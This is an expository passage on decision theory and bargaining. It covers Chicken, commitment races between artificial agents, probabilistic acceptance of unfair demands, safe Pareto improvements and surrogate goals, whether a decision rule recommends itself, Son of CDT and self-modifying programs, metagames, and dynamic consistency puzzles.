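The game of Chicken has the same conflict in a simpler form, because both players have the same options.

| | Bob swerves | Bob drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | 0 each | Alice −1, Bob 5 |
| Alice drives straight | Alice 5, Bob −1 | −100 each |

Suppose Alice thinks there is a 2% chance that Bob will drive straight whatever she does, and a 98% chance that he will swerve if she commits to driving straight. Her expected payoff from committing is then 0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 100 = 2.9. If her policy is to swerve, she expects Bob to foresee this and drive straight, which leaves her with −1. She should commit as long as the chance that Bob won't adapt is below about 5.7%. But Bob may believe the same about her, in which case both drive straight and crash.

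They could avoid this if they knew that they reasoned exactly alike. If Alice followed functional decision theory, she would then treat her choice as settling Bob's too, and she would swerve because she would rather they both swerved than both crashed. If they could watch the same coin toss, they could let it decide who swerves, for an average payoff of 2 each. But Alice and Bob may reason differently, and each can hope that the other will adapt.

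Game theorists often predict that players will reach an equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player could gain by changing only their own. If the drivers in Chicken don't randomise, the game has two equilibria, one where Alice drives straight and Bob swerves, and one where they do the reverse. Each driver prefers the equilibrium where they drive straight, but if both drive straight, they crash. In *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026), DiGiovanni argues that common ways of thinking about bargaining are confused, and one of his main criticisms is of the assumption that agents play an equilibrium. He prefers to start from what the agents can reasonably believe about each other.

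### Commitment races

Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* describes how agents can rush to commit before they have thought enough. His argument concerns forward-looking agents, who don't care whether someone's past malice produced the options they now face. Such agents will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they have a reputation to protect. Whoever commits first can therefore largely control what the others do. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so these agents have a strong incentive to do it as early as possible.

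Which commitment comes first depends on what each agent has learned about the others' commitments when it chooses, not on clock time. Suppose Alice works out on Monday what Bob will do on Friday, and adapts her plans to it. If Bob will choose without considering Alice, his commitment effectively came first. Being good at predicting other people can thus be a disadvantage, since Alice adapts to Bob only because she could predict him.

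Kokotajlo's main example is a pair of artificial agents that think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to resist and punish bullies. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later, they go to war.

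The two solutions can differ considerably. Suppose the agents are dividing $100, and one values every dollar equally while the other has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives $66.67 to the agent that can use all the money and $33.33 to the other, so that each gets two-thirds of its maximum. If each agent favours the solution that gives it more, their demands add up to $116.67, and each thinks it is resisting an unfair demand from the other.

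Kokotajlo argues that clever agents who foresee this may still commit while they are ignorant, because each gains by committing sooner, even though they would benefit as a group from learning more first. He answers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people by saying that artificial agents could bind themselves more easily. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) also suggests this.

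Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races were a big problem. In later discussions he still treated them as a priority but was fairly optimistic, partly because real agents usually start with some defences against exploitation. Someone who expects to meet many such agents has less reason to bully, because bullying would mostly lead to fights.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposes a way to stop a small overlap between two sides' commitments from causing a disaster. The method requires each side to choose its commitments without accidentally imagining the other accurately enough to come under threat. An update to the essay expresses less certainty than before, but still gives the method a 75% chance of working.

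### Soto's argument about priors

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that updatelessness doesn't solve commitment races. An updateless agent must use its prior to decide which facts its later choices will depend on. In a game of Chicken, if Alice lets her choice depend on Bob's, she can avoid a crash, but Bob can exploit this by driving straight. If she doesn't, she keeps her bargaining power but may crash. Soto thinks there is no general rule for which choice is better, because that depends on what Alice believes about other drivers.

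Her prior can also affect how long she is willing to think. If she starts out confident that most drivers yield, she may want to commit at once, because working out what Bob will do could weaken her position. Bob could still influence her if she learned everything she could and decided afterwards which facts to act on, because that decision would depend on what she had learned.

Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it can learn anything and still respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Learning that Bob has committed himself therefore doesn't force Alice to swerve, and anyone who punished her just for knowing something would lose something by doing so. Soto agreed that she can safely learn about Bob. His concern was whether her choice should depend on what she learns, and agents with different priors will answer that question differently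 and may clash.

Yudkowsky has also questioned whether commitment races would happen between rational agents. Other theorists used to insist that rational agents must betray each other in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, but he suspected there was an alternative and looked for one. He recommends being similarly suspicious of the claim that whoever commits first, in the relevant sense, will take $9 when two agents divide $10. He finds the claim especially doubtful if it implies that the weaker reasoner wins.

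Soto uses an analogy to the board game Go to question whether very intelligent agents would work out how to avoid these conflicts. A more intelligent player finds it easier to beat a human, but not to beat a copy of itself. Similarly, as bargainers become more intelligent, they get better both at reaching agreements and at taking more than their share. It is an open question which of these abilities would grow faster.

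Another participant in the discussion returned to the idea of setting aside observations but not calculations, because then nobody would need to commit before thinking. Soto replied that other agents might not do the same and could exploit those who did. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* likewise finds no strong reason to expect advanced AI systems to bargain in similar enough ways to agree on fair demands.

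### Giving in some of the time

Yudkowsky's answer to the $9 demand is to accept it with a set probability. Suppose one player proposes how to divide $10, and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. If the responder is known to accept any offer, proposers will offer her very little. If she always rejects less than $5, proposers have a reason to be fair, but she gets nothing from those who demand $9 anyway.

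Under Yudkowsky's policy, the responder accepts an unfair offer just rarely enough that the proposer can expect less from it than from a fair one. If his fair share is $5 and he demands $9, she accepts slightly less than 5/9 of the time. At 55%, he can expect 0.55 × $9 = $4.95, and she can expect 55 cents. If he demands $6, she accepts slightly less than 5/6 of the time. He still gains nothing by asking for too much, but a small excess, which might be an honest mistake, seldom ruins the deal.

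In Chicken, the fair value is 2, the average each driver gets if a coin flip decides who swerves. If Bob insists on driving straight, Alice can swerve 97% of the time. Bob then expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, less than the 2 he would expect from agreeing to the coin flip. Alice expects 0.97 × (−1) − 0.03 × 100 = −3.97, which is worse than the −1 she would get by always swerving but much better than crashing every time.

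Whether this policy is worth having depends on how many drivers ignore it. Let u be the chance that Alice's opponent drives straight whatever her policy is, and suppose that all other opponents agree to toss a coin if her policy gives them a reason to.

| Alice's policy when the other driver insists on going straight | Expected value | Better than always swerving if |
|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | −1 | |
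| Never swerve | 2 − 102u | u is below about 2.9% |
| Swerve 97% of the time | 2 − 5.97u | u is below about 50% |

Swerving most of the time thus lets her resist exploitation even if nearly half of other drivers are too stubborn to respond. The woman with the secret could use the same approach. If publishing costs the blackmailer $500 and she pays 83% of the time, he loses an average of $2 by threatening her. A stubborn blackmailer would cost her an average of $253 rather than $1,000. For her to do better than someone who always pays, responsive blackmailers would only need to be about one and a half times as common as stubborn ones.

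But she can choose the right probability only if she knows what publishing would cost him. If it cost him only $100 and she paid 83% of the time, he would make an average profit of $66. If she knows nothing about his payoffs, defenders of the policy recommend that she always refuse, which again exposes her to the full $1,000 loss.

### Aggressors who have already committed

Alice's 3% chance of driving straight deters Bob only if he takes it into account before he commits himself. If he expects other drivers to swerve, he may commit without considering it. Critics of the proposal therefore distinguish between what is rational for Bob once he knows her policy and what seemed worthwhile to him beforehand. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that agents with sufficiently extreme preferences or priors might think the risk of conflict worth taking.

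With these payoffs, Bob's prior need not be very extreme. Suppose a fraction v of drivers always swerve and the rest swerve 97% of the time. If Bob always drives straight, he can expect 5v + 1.85(1 − v), which exceeds the fair value of 2 when v is above about 4.8%. The threshold is this low because against the other drivers he expects only 0.15 less than the fair value. If those drivers swerved only 90% of the time, v would have to be above about 71%. But each of them would then lose an average of 10.9 whenever they met someone who always drove straight.

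Bob can use the same reasoning to defend his aggression. Just as Alice refuses to adapt fully to his demand to give him a reason to make a fair one, he can refuse to adapt to her policy to give her a reason to abandon it. Any advantage for the targets would have to come from something besides the rule, such as the ability of many targets to cooperate against aggressors, and other factors might favour the aggressors.

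Another difficulty is that the rule may give aggressors a reason to make themselves unresponsive. Alice should obviously swerve for a boulder rolling across the road, since boulders don't respond to anyone's policy, so an aggressor would like to be equally unresponsive. Defenders reply that she should swerve for natural boulders but resist an agent who has made himself like one in order to influence her. To do that, she would need to know how he became so stubborn, which may be hard to find out. A company can do much the same by sending a representative with no authority to negotiate, and the customer may not know whether anyone chose that arrangement to make him give in.

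The method also depends on what each side thinks is fair. In the earlier example of dividing $100, the first agent demands $66.67 because it thinks that is its fair share, but the second thinks the first should get only $50. If the second agent follows Yudkowsky's method, it accepts the demand slightly less than 50/66.67, or 75%, of the time. That is far better than certain war, but they still fail to agree in about a quarter of cases, even though neither was trying to cheat.

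The two sides would agree more often if they revised their ideas of fairness after each failure to agree. But an agent that did this could expect others to reject fair offers to shift its standards. Yudkowsky's version lets children who are learning to play together converge on a shared standard, but defenders of the method don't think adults should revise theirs when dealing with strangers whose interests conflict with their own. One critic worried that in complicated real situations, where people can disagree about many things at once, a fixed standard might do almost as badly as never giving in.

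### Conditional and delayed commitments

Alice and Bob could do better if each could make a commitment that depended on the other's. Programs in open-source game theory can make such commitments, and game theorists have studied them since at least 2004. One such program for Chicken uses a shared coin toss to decide who swerves if the other program is identical, and otherwise swerves 97% of the time. If both drivers submit it, they never crash and each gets 2 on average.

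But Bob might prefer a version that makes Alice swerve 70% of the time. The two programs would then differ, and the drivers would have to bargain over which to use. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* distinguishes such bargaining problems from problems like the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the players agree on what they would do if they could coordinate. A program that secures cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma may not help when each side wants a different agreement.

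In the boomerang protocol, Alice and Bob register their commitments with a system that records the time, but the commitments don't become binding until a fixed period has passed. Before the period ends, each driver submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment. A decision may depend on another driver's decision only if that driver's commitment becomes binding earlier.

Suppose the period is one minute, Alice commits to driving straight, and Bob does the same a second later without seeing her commitment. In an ordinary game of Chicken, they would now crash. Under the protocol, Bob can submit "withdraw unless Alice withdraws". Alice then keeps her commitment and Bob swerves. The decisions stay sealed because otherwise the drivers would race to announce them. Another rule lets Bob offer Alice something for withdrawing, such as a small payment and a public statement that she is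 the braver driver.

The protocol doesn't force Bob to make his decision conditional, and he might drive straight anyway to gain a reputation for ruthlessness. It also fails if people can make commitments outside it, so everyone would have to accept the same system. And because it determines priority from the times at which commitments were recorded, it can't rank people who never made one.

### Safe Pareto improvements

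Another approach tries to make failed bargaining less harmful without deciding who should get what. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes some people better off and nobody worse off. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced *safe* Pareto improvements in 2022. In the broad sense now used, these are changes to how agents bargain that make all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with.

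Suppose two countries are disputing territory worth 100, a war would cost each of them 20, and one country has a 60% chance of winning. If they fight, the likelier winner can expect 40 and the other 20. They could instead agree that if talks fail, they will accept the result of a simulated war or a lottery with the same odds. They could then expect 60 and 40. Neither has to give up its demands or accept the other's idea of fairness.

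Agents can also use surrogate goals, an idea that Oesterheld proposed in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named in 2017, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. An agent designs its successor to care slightly more about some new goal than about the agent's own. The successor might hate to see a certain nonsense word in print. Blackmailers would then threaten to print the word, and if one carried out the threat, the original agent would lose nothing it cared about. The successor must not give in more readily than the agent would have, or it will attract more threats.

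The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group working to prevent conflict between AI systems, published a plan for studying such methods in April 2026. In the *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. He thinks advanced systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but that a hasty commitment could rule them out. The plan includes testing whether current AI models would make such commitments. In its *Summer Update 2026*, the group reported some initial work on this but said it had very few people available.

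DiGiovanni discusses several reasons an agent may have not to join a safe Pareto improvement, even if everyone would benefit from it. If failed talks no longer lead to war, the other side may demand more. An agent can guard against this by joining only if the other side's demands are the same as they would have been without its participation. But if the other side expects the agent to join, it could still demand 60% whether or not the agent does. It would have demanded only 50% had it known that the agent would not join. The agents may also insist on different safe Pareto improvements and so have to bargain over those.

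DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give conditions under which each agent would choose to take part. In their version, no agent ends up worse off than if it had given in completely to the other. Two agents that made incompatible demands of 60% each would therefore each get at least the equivalent of 40%. The result depends on assumptions about what agents believe about those who decline to take part, and it requires that each agent can verify how the other would have responded to different commitments.

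Agents that can't verify so much in advance may still be able to use some safe Pareto improvements. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can check only afterwards. It shows that determining whether a safe Pareto improvement exists can be done efficiently in some cases but is computationally hard in others.

The 2024 result also assumes that agents commit independently, so it doesn't cover an agent that announces its commitment early, hoping to influence everyone else, as agents in a commitment race do. DiGiovanni reports that, in unpublished work, the main argument doesn't seem to depend on this assumption, but he plans to check what happens when one side moves first.

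## Applying the rule to itself

An agent could commit to following the hypothetical precommitment rule, just as she could commit to paying a driver or refusing a blackmailer. If following the rule would lead her to commit to a different one, she seems to have a reason to abandon the original rule as soon as she adopts it.

We can treat the rule as an operation that takes a decision theory and a vantage point, and returns the policy that a follower of that theory would bind herself to from there. For example, given CDT and a time before Omega has tossed its coin or predicted anything, the operation returns a policy of paying $100 on tails. We can then apply the operation again by asking what policy an agent who accepts that answer would bind herself to. The rule is stable under repeated application if she would choose the same policy.

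### When a second application changes nothing

The rule is stable if the agent reapplies it with the same prior, values, scoring method and available policies. Let V(π) be the score of a policy π, calculated with that prior, those values and that scoring method. Let π* be the best available policy, so that V(π*) ≥ V(π) for every available π. When the agent applies the rule again, she compares the same scores, so π* is still the best and she chooses it again.

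The same reasoning covers a choice between rules. Following a rule means acting on some policy, and if other people care only about how she would act, the rule is worth as much as that policy. No rule leads to a policy that scores higher than π*, and the precommitment rule leads to π*, so no other rule does better. But a rule can be worth more than the acts it leads to if someone rewards the way people choose, such as an eccentric millionaire who rewards people for choosing in alphabetical order, whatever they choose.

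For example, McAllister notes that an updateless program that compares whole mappings never has to calculate expected utilities again as long as it remembers which mapping was best.

Ties between policies complicate the proof. In the earlier example, two copies of a program win a prize only if one answers A and the other B. Answering A in room 1 and B in room 2 is as good a policy as the reverse, so each answer belongs to some best policy in each room. A program that may give any answer belonging to a best policy could answer A in both rooms and win nothing. Meacham's rule has this weakness, which is also why it lets Eve eat the whole apple. To be sure of getting the best score, an agent has to pick one of the best policies and keep to it.

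The proof also assumes that the agent's prior, values, scoring method and options all stay the same between applications. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski discusses the general problem of whether an agent's good properties survive when it modifies itself. He thinks a desirable property will rarely survive in isolation, because any argument that it survives relies on other properties that must also survive.

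### Self-recommending rules

In 1982, the philosopher Brian Skyrms asked whether decision theories recommend their own use. He pointed out that choosing a method for making decisions is itself a decision, so one can apply the method to that choice. He called a method self-recommending for a given sequence of decision problems if it recommends itself for those problems.

Meacham turns this into a definition by comparing the set of strategies that describe how a follower of the rule might act with the set that the rule ranks highest given particular credences and utilities. The rule is self-recommending relative to those credences and utilities if every strategy in the first set is also in the second.

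Meacham doesn't expect a good rule to pass this test from every perspective. Suppose an agent knows that a coin landed heads but also knows that she will forget this before she can bet on it. She would rather always bet on heads than follow EDT after she forgets. This isn't a fault in EDT, because she will have less information by then. Similarly, someone who cares about happiness now but expects to care only about money later would rather not follow EDT after the change. Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to update their beliefs in the standard way, keep the same values and almost certainly follow the rule.

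Both standard theories still fail. EDT fails with the transparent boxes and CDT fails with Eve's apple, because in each case another strategy scores higher by the theory's own method. Both theories would pass in these cases if the agents could bind themselves.

Meacham thinks cohesive decision theory is self-recommending in the right way, but he advises caution. His definition of self-recommendation was meant for rules that depend only on an agent's current beliefs, current utilities and options. His second formula has this form, but his first doesn't. Eve's case raises a further difficulty, since one of the strategies the rule permits leads to her expulsion from Eden and is certainly not among the best.

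Yudkowsky and Soares think it matters a great deal whether a decision theory recommends itself. A follower of CDT would, if she could, stop using CDT for future dilemmas while still using it for any Newcomb-like problem already under way. They joke about having to hide decision theory textbooks from loved ones, who might adopt the "correct" theory and do worse. They report that some causal theorists, including Burgess and Joyce, accept that rational agents can be inconsistent over time in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather reserve the word "rational" for procedures that our best theory of how to act endorses.

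Even if a good theory has to recommend itself, a bad one can do so too. The rule "choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet" would pick "alphabetical order" over "causal decision theory". So stability might rule out some theories, but it can't show that any particular one is right.

### A vantage point that moves

Suppose the agent applies the operation before Omega tosses its coin and again after learning that the coin landed tails. She can choose between two rules. Under one, she judges policies from before the toss and therefore pays, while under the other she judges them from after the toss and therefore refuses.

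| When she chooses the rule | Judge from before the toss | Judge from after the toss |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | $4,950 | $0 |
| After the coin has landed tails | −$100 | $0 |

Both before and after the toss, she prefers to judge by the beliefs she has at the time. If she keeps judging by her beliefs from before the toss, applying the rule again changes nothing, but if she updates them between applications, her policy changes from paying to refusing.

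A defender of the rule can say that the vantage point is supposed to stay fixed. But stability doesn't determine where to fix it, because an agent who fixed it after the toss would also be satisfied with her choice. The right place depends on which prior the agent should use, and a defender has to justify that independently.

An agent can also change its policy without learning anything surprising. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine a program that follows CDT and will play a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The program can rewrite itself before someone copies it, and each copy can rewrite itself afterward.

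If the program rewrites itself to cooperate before it is copied, it causes both players to cooperate and can expect 2 instead of 1, so it should rewrite itself. After the copying, each player treats the other's choice as beyond its control. If the other cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1. A program that did not rewrite itself before the copying will therefore not do so afterward, even though its goal has not changed and both copies would still gain if both rewrote themselves.

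Soares and Fallenstein use "optimization target" to mean an agent's preferences together with its way of working out what would happen. If the agent follows CDT, this target changes as more of the world moves beyond its causal influence. The agent would give something up to prevent that change, and could prevent it by continuing to evaluate later choices from the standpoint of the present moment.

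### Son of CDT

Suppose a program that follows CDT can rewrite itself in any way. According to Soares and Fallenstein, it should become a program that always does what would have been best, judged by causal effects from the moment of the rewrite onward. Decision theorists call the result Son of CDT.

As Arbital's *Son of CDT* explains, the new program takes one box in Newcomb's problem if Omega made its prediction by examining the new program. It takes both boxes if Omega examined the original and worked out what the original would become. Any programs the new one later creates will keep the same cut-off, the moment when the original first wrote the new code. A comment on the essay *Can you control the past* likewise says that Son of CDT still neglects correlations that existed before the change.

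To see why the cut-off is there, suppose Omega scans the program at 6:59, the program rewrites itself at 7:00, and it faces the boxes at 8:00. At 7:00 the program thinks the opaque box will contain the million with some probability q, which its rewriting can no longer affect. A successor that takes one box can expect q × $1,000,000, and one that takes both can expect $1,000 more. The program therefore writes in an exception for predictions based on scans before 7:00. Omega foresaw this exception at 6:59 and left the opaque box empty, so the successor gets $1,000 instead of a million.

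Son of CDT is stable under repeated application because its successors have no reason to change the cut-off. But it does badly whenever a prediction depends on the agent as it was before the change. The scoring method used to choose the new program treated such predictions as unaffected by the choice, and applying the same method again can't correct this.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that other people could exploit the gap. In their Retro Blackmail problem, an honest researcher has obtained a trading program's original code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the program $150 million each unless the program pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the program will pay. The program can rewrite itself after he gets the code but before he decides whether to release the virus.

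If the program would rewrite itself to refuse, the researcher could work this out from the original code and would leave the program alone. But a program that follows CDT treats the researcher's prediction as something it can't affect. If he expects it to refuse, it has no need to rewrite itself, and if he expects it to pay, he will release the virus anyway and refusing will cost it an extra $50 million. It therefore leaves itself vulnerable. If it is certain that he expects it to pay, it would even give up $49 million to stop someone from making it refuse.

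Evaluating whole policies doesn't by itself solve this problem. Soares and Fallenstein note that an updateless version of CDT refuses ordinary blackmail, where the program can commit itself before the researcher obtains its code, but still pays in Retro Blackmail. They think the agent must also account for the logical connection between its decision and the researcher's prediction.

One objection to this description of Son of CDT is that a follower of CDT wants whichever successor will bring about the best results. A successor without the cut-off would find more full boxes, so a follower of CDT would have no reason to add the cut-off. Defenders of the description reply that the objection assumes that choosing a better successor changes Omega's prediction. If Omega has already made the prediction, a follower of CDT doesn't count the full box as an effect of its choice. An agent that did count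 it would have taken one box to begin with.

The disagreement is partly about which successors are available. A program that can write separate instructions for every case will add the exception. But if it has to choose between plain CDT and a simple policy of always taking one box, it should choose the one-box policy as long as enough of the predictors it expects to meet will examine it after the change. Critics also point out that the best successor depends on what other agents reward, so "Son of CDT" may not name any single decision theory. An opponent hoping to exploit the cut-off must also know that the program descends from a follower of CDT, which the program may be able to hide.

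Starting from EDT gives a different result. Suppose an agent that follows EDT rewrites itself after Omega's prediction but before learning anything about the boxes. It still regards taking one box as evidence that the million is there, so it writes a successor that takes one box, whereas Son of CDT takes both. Applying the rule repeatedly can therefore lead to different stable policies depending on which theory the agent starts with, and their stability is no reason for the agent to prefer one to another.

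### Expecting not to comply

A real binding act would guarantee that the agent followed her policy, but the rule does not. This is why the rule goes wrong when it sends Meacham's drinker to the bar.

Suppose a sober evening at the bar is worth 10 to her, staying at home is worth 0, and an evening of drinking is worth −50. She thinks there is a 90% chance that she will drink if she goes. The policy "go and stay sober" is worth 10 if she follows it, but the expected value of going is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 50 = −44.

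Whether she should adopt the rule depends on what she assumes about her own compliance. If she again assumes that she will comply, the rule still looks like the best one available. If she goes by what she actually expects to do, a plain resolution to stay at home is better, so the rule doesn't recommend itself.

She could avoid this by using her honest expectations from the beginning, and scoring each policy by what would happen if she *tried* to follow it. She would then stay at home unless her chance of drinking was below one in six, and applying the rule a second time would give the same answer. But this version is less demanding than Meacham's. For example, someone who expects to lose her nerve in front of a live bomb gets little credit for adopting a policy of taking it. It also gives weak-willed people an excuse, since the more certain an agent is that she will break a promise, the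 less reason she has to adopt a policy of keeping it.

Meacham excludes the drinker's case when he asks whether theories recommend themselves, because the drinker expects to break the rule. That is reasonable for judging whether a theory endorses its own advice, but a person deciding which rule to live by must also consider how well she will follow it.

### Opponents who respond at every level

The proof of stability also assumes that the set of available policies stays the same. But if other people can respond to an agent's policy, she can adopt a policy for responding to their responses, and they can respond to that. This happens in a commitment race, because each agent can commit to ignoring the other's commitments.

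If each player's policy depends on the other's, defining both at once can lead to a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the example of one player who tries to do the same as the other, while the other tries to do the opposite. They can't both succeed. If each tries to copy the other, they could both cooperate or both defect, and their strategies don't determine which. *Confusions re*, a forum post about higher-level game theory, compares the first case to Matching Pennies, a game where one player wants to match and the other doesn't. The usual solution is to let players randomise.

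The game theorist Nigel Howard avoided the loops by arranging the games in levels. The bottom level is an ordinary game between two players, Row and Column. At the second level, Column chooses a function that gives a response to each of Row's acts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma there are four such functions: always cooperate, always defect, imitate Row, or do the opposite. At the third level, Row chooses a function that gives a response to each of those four, and so on. Howard called these higher-level games metagames.

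At the third level, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Suppose Column chooses to imitate, and Row cooperates with an imitator but defects against the other three strategies. With the payoffs from the copying example, each gets 2. If Row defected, Column would too, and Row would get 1. If Column switched to always defecting, Row would defect and Column would get 1. Column would get 0 from either of the other two strategies, so neither player can gain by changing alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that every higher level also has an equilibrium in which both get the reward for cooperating. However, mutual defection remains an equilibrium too.

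The outcome is less stable in Chicken. Suppose that at each level, the player with the newest set of responses makes the best reply. When Bob can respond to what Alice does, she drives straight and he swerves. When she can respond to his way of responding, he chooses to drive straight whatever she does, so she swerves. If he can respond to her strategy in turn, she chooses to drive straight whatever strategy he adopts, and he swerves again. The advantage changes hands at every level, and there is no highest level. The number of strategies available to the player with the newest responses also grows very fast, from 4 at the second level to 16 at the third and 65,536 at the fourth.

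Nothing in the hierarchy determines which level the players are on or who gets to imitate whom. Another question, raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is why either player should expect the other to carry out an intention when ignoring it would be better for that player. Someone who follows the precommitment rule can answer that question, but still needs to know at which level to imagine committing herself. Howard (1976), in *Prisoner's dilemma*, presented his solution as descriptive, not as advice on what players should do.

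The philosopher Peter Danielson asks the more practical question of how to design a program that would do well against many others. The designer has to write some definite program, which ends the regress. But some pairs of programs never reach a decision, because each needs the other's decision before it can make its own. Danielson built a program that cooperates with copies of itself and defects against programs that always defect. It also defects against programs that always cooperate, since it can do so without losing their cooperation.

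### Making exceptions

An agent who has settled on a policy will sometimes want to make an exception to it. A teacher who never accepts late work may regret this when a student's mother dies. Under the rule, she should ask how she would have wanted to treat bereaved students when she set the policy. Few students will be bereaved, and granting them extensions won't make bereavement more common, so her best policy would have included this exception from the start.

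Other excuses are easier to abuse. Suppose two people play a Prisoner's Dilemma a hundred times, with the same payoffs as before, and one of them defects and says that her finger slipped. Assume that real slips happen once in a hundred rounds. If the other player punishes every claimed slip with two rounds of mutual defection, he loses 2 from a real slip and another 2 from the punishment. His partner won't fake a slip, because she would gain 1 and then lose 2. If he always forgives her, he loses only 2 per slip, but she can fake one whenever she likes. With ten fake slips and one real one, he would lose 22.

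After the first slip, forgiving his partner just this once and never accepting the excuse again seems better than punishing her, because it saves him 2 and still protects him in future. But he will be able to make the same argument after the second slip. If she can foresee that, she has no reason to believe his "never again", and each exception makes another more likely.

He can use the precommitment rule to resist. He would have wanted to commit in advance to refusing the excuse, so he should refuse it the first time. Anyone who wants him to make an exception has to show that he should make it in every such case.

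This works only if he can say what counts as such a case. Every slip is unique if he describes it in enough detail, and a policy for "slips in round 37 on a rainy Tuesday" will hardly ever apply again. His partner may also disagree about what he would have wanted to commit to. After a breach, both players benefit from finding an excuse to skip the punishment, so they will tend to exploit any vagueness. A negotiator therefore often does better to name definite conditions that other people can check.

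### Good choices that make a bad policy

An agent who makes the best commitment in each case may not end up with the best policy overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a puzzle that Quinn developed from an example of Parfit's. A medical device sends a current through your body. Every day for ten years, you can leave it as it is or turn it up one setting and collect $1,000. You can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so turning it up seems the better choice each day. If you do so every day, you end up with about $3.65 million and in so much pain that you would give back all the money to return to the first setting.

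If you consider only day 200, you would have wanted to commit to turning the setting up that day, and the same is true of every other day. A policy for the whole ten years could instead be to stop at a setting you can live with.

Updateless decision theory had a version of this problem. *UDT1.01*, a series of forum posts, quotes Dai as having assumed that a program that chose the best output for each input would also follow the best overall strategy. Dai then found an apparent counterexample, which led to the later version that compares whole mappings from inputs to outputs.

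A simple game shows how a program can get stuck with a worse policy. Suppose it runs once in a red room and once in a blue room, with two buttons in each. It wins $100 if it presses button 1 in both rooms, $200 if it presses button 2 in both, and nothing otherwise. If it currently presses button 1 in both, switching buttons in only one room would cost it the $100. The policy is therefore stable when the program reviews each room separately, even though it wins only half of what the program could win.

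In one formal treatment of CDT, whole plans and single choices agree for an agent whose values stay the same and who receives no new information. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) proves that a policy has the same causal value whether the agent imagines fixing only her next act or all her future acts, because fixing future acts by intervention gives her no extra evidence about the world. Evidential decision theory has two versions that can differ, one based on the next act and the other on the whole policy. Under both versions, an agent who could look inside Newcomb's opaque box would avoid doing so, because she would take both boxes once she had seen its contents.

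The agreement can fail if deciding on a plan changes what the agent believes about a predictor. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz calls a plan choosable if the agent could rationally choose it as a whole, and implementable if she could rationally perform each of its acts when the time came. He returns to Ahmed's problem, in which the agent takes one or two boxes and then bets on whether the prediction was right. In his version she can also toss a fair coin to decide how many boxes to take, and the predictor can't foresee how the coin will land.

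Schwarz thinks that if the agent chooses one act at a time, she should take one box and bet that the prediction was right, for a total of $125. But she can't rationally choose this as a complete plan. Once she settled on it, she would expect the predictor to have foreseen that she would take one box, and taking both boxes and betting that the prediction was wrong would then be worth $175. The only plan she can stably choose is to toss the coin and bet that the prediction was wrong, which has an expected value of $75.

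An agent who could bind herself would therefore do worse by doing so. This result seems to conflict with the idea behind the precommitment rule, but it depends on how she scores her plans. If she scored them evidentially, "one box, bet that the prediction was right" would score highest, at $125, and she would commit herself to it.

Schwarz also describes a case where a plan stops being rational once the agent is halfway through it. She is offered two buttons, one after the other, and can press or skip each. A predictor has foreseen what she will do. If the predictor expected her to press only the first button, she gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 for anything else. If it expected any other choice, she gets $10 for pressing both and nothing otherwise.

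At the start, pressing only the first button is not a stable plan, because if the predictor expected it, pressing neither would pay more. The only stable plan is to press both, for $10. Once the agent has pressed the first button, she can no longer press neither, so stopping there is now stable too and would pay $12. On Schwarz's preferred version of CDT, an agent chooses the best of the stable options, so she should abandon her plan and not press the second button, even though all she has learned is that she has carried out the plan's first half.

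In the comments, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow offered an example in which reconsidering costs the agent money. She takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and can then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one, with A coming after C. A reliable predictor has predicted which box she will end up with and left it empty, put $100 in the one after it, and put a bill for $100 in the remaining one.

She has no reason to plan to take A and exchange it for B, because she could take B at the start and save $60. But once she is holding A, exchanging it looks better whatever she believes about the prediction. If the predictor expected her to keep A, then B contains $100, and she gains $40 after the fee. If the predictor expected her to end up with B, then A contains the bill, and paying $60 for an empty box is better than owing $100. So a follower of CDT pays $60 for an empty box she could have had for nothing.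 Schwarz agreed that she has to switch at the second stage if the predictor can foresee how she will resolve her indecision, and he found the case worrying.
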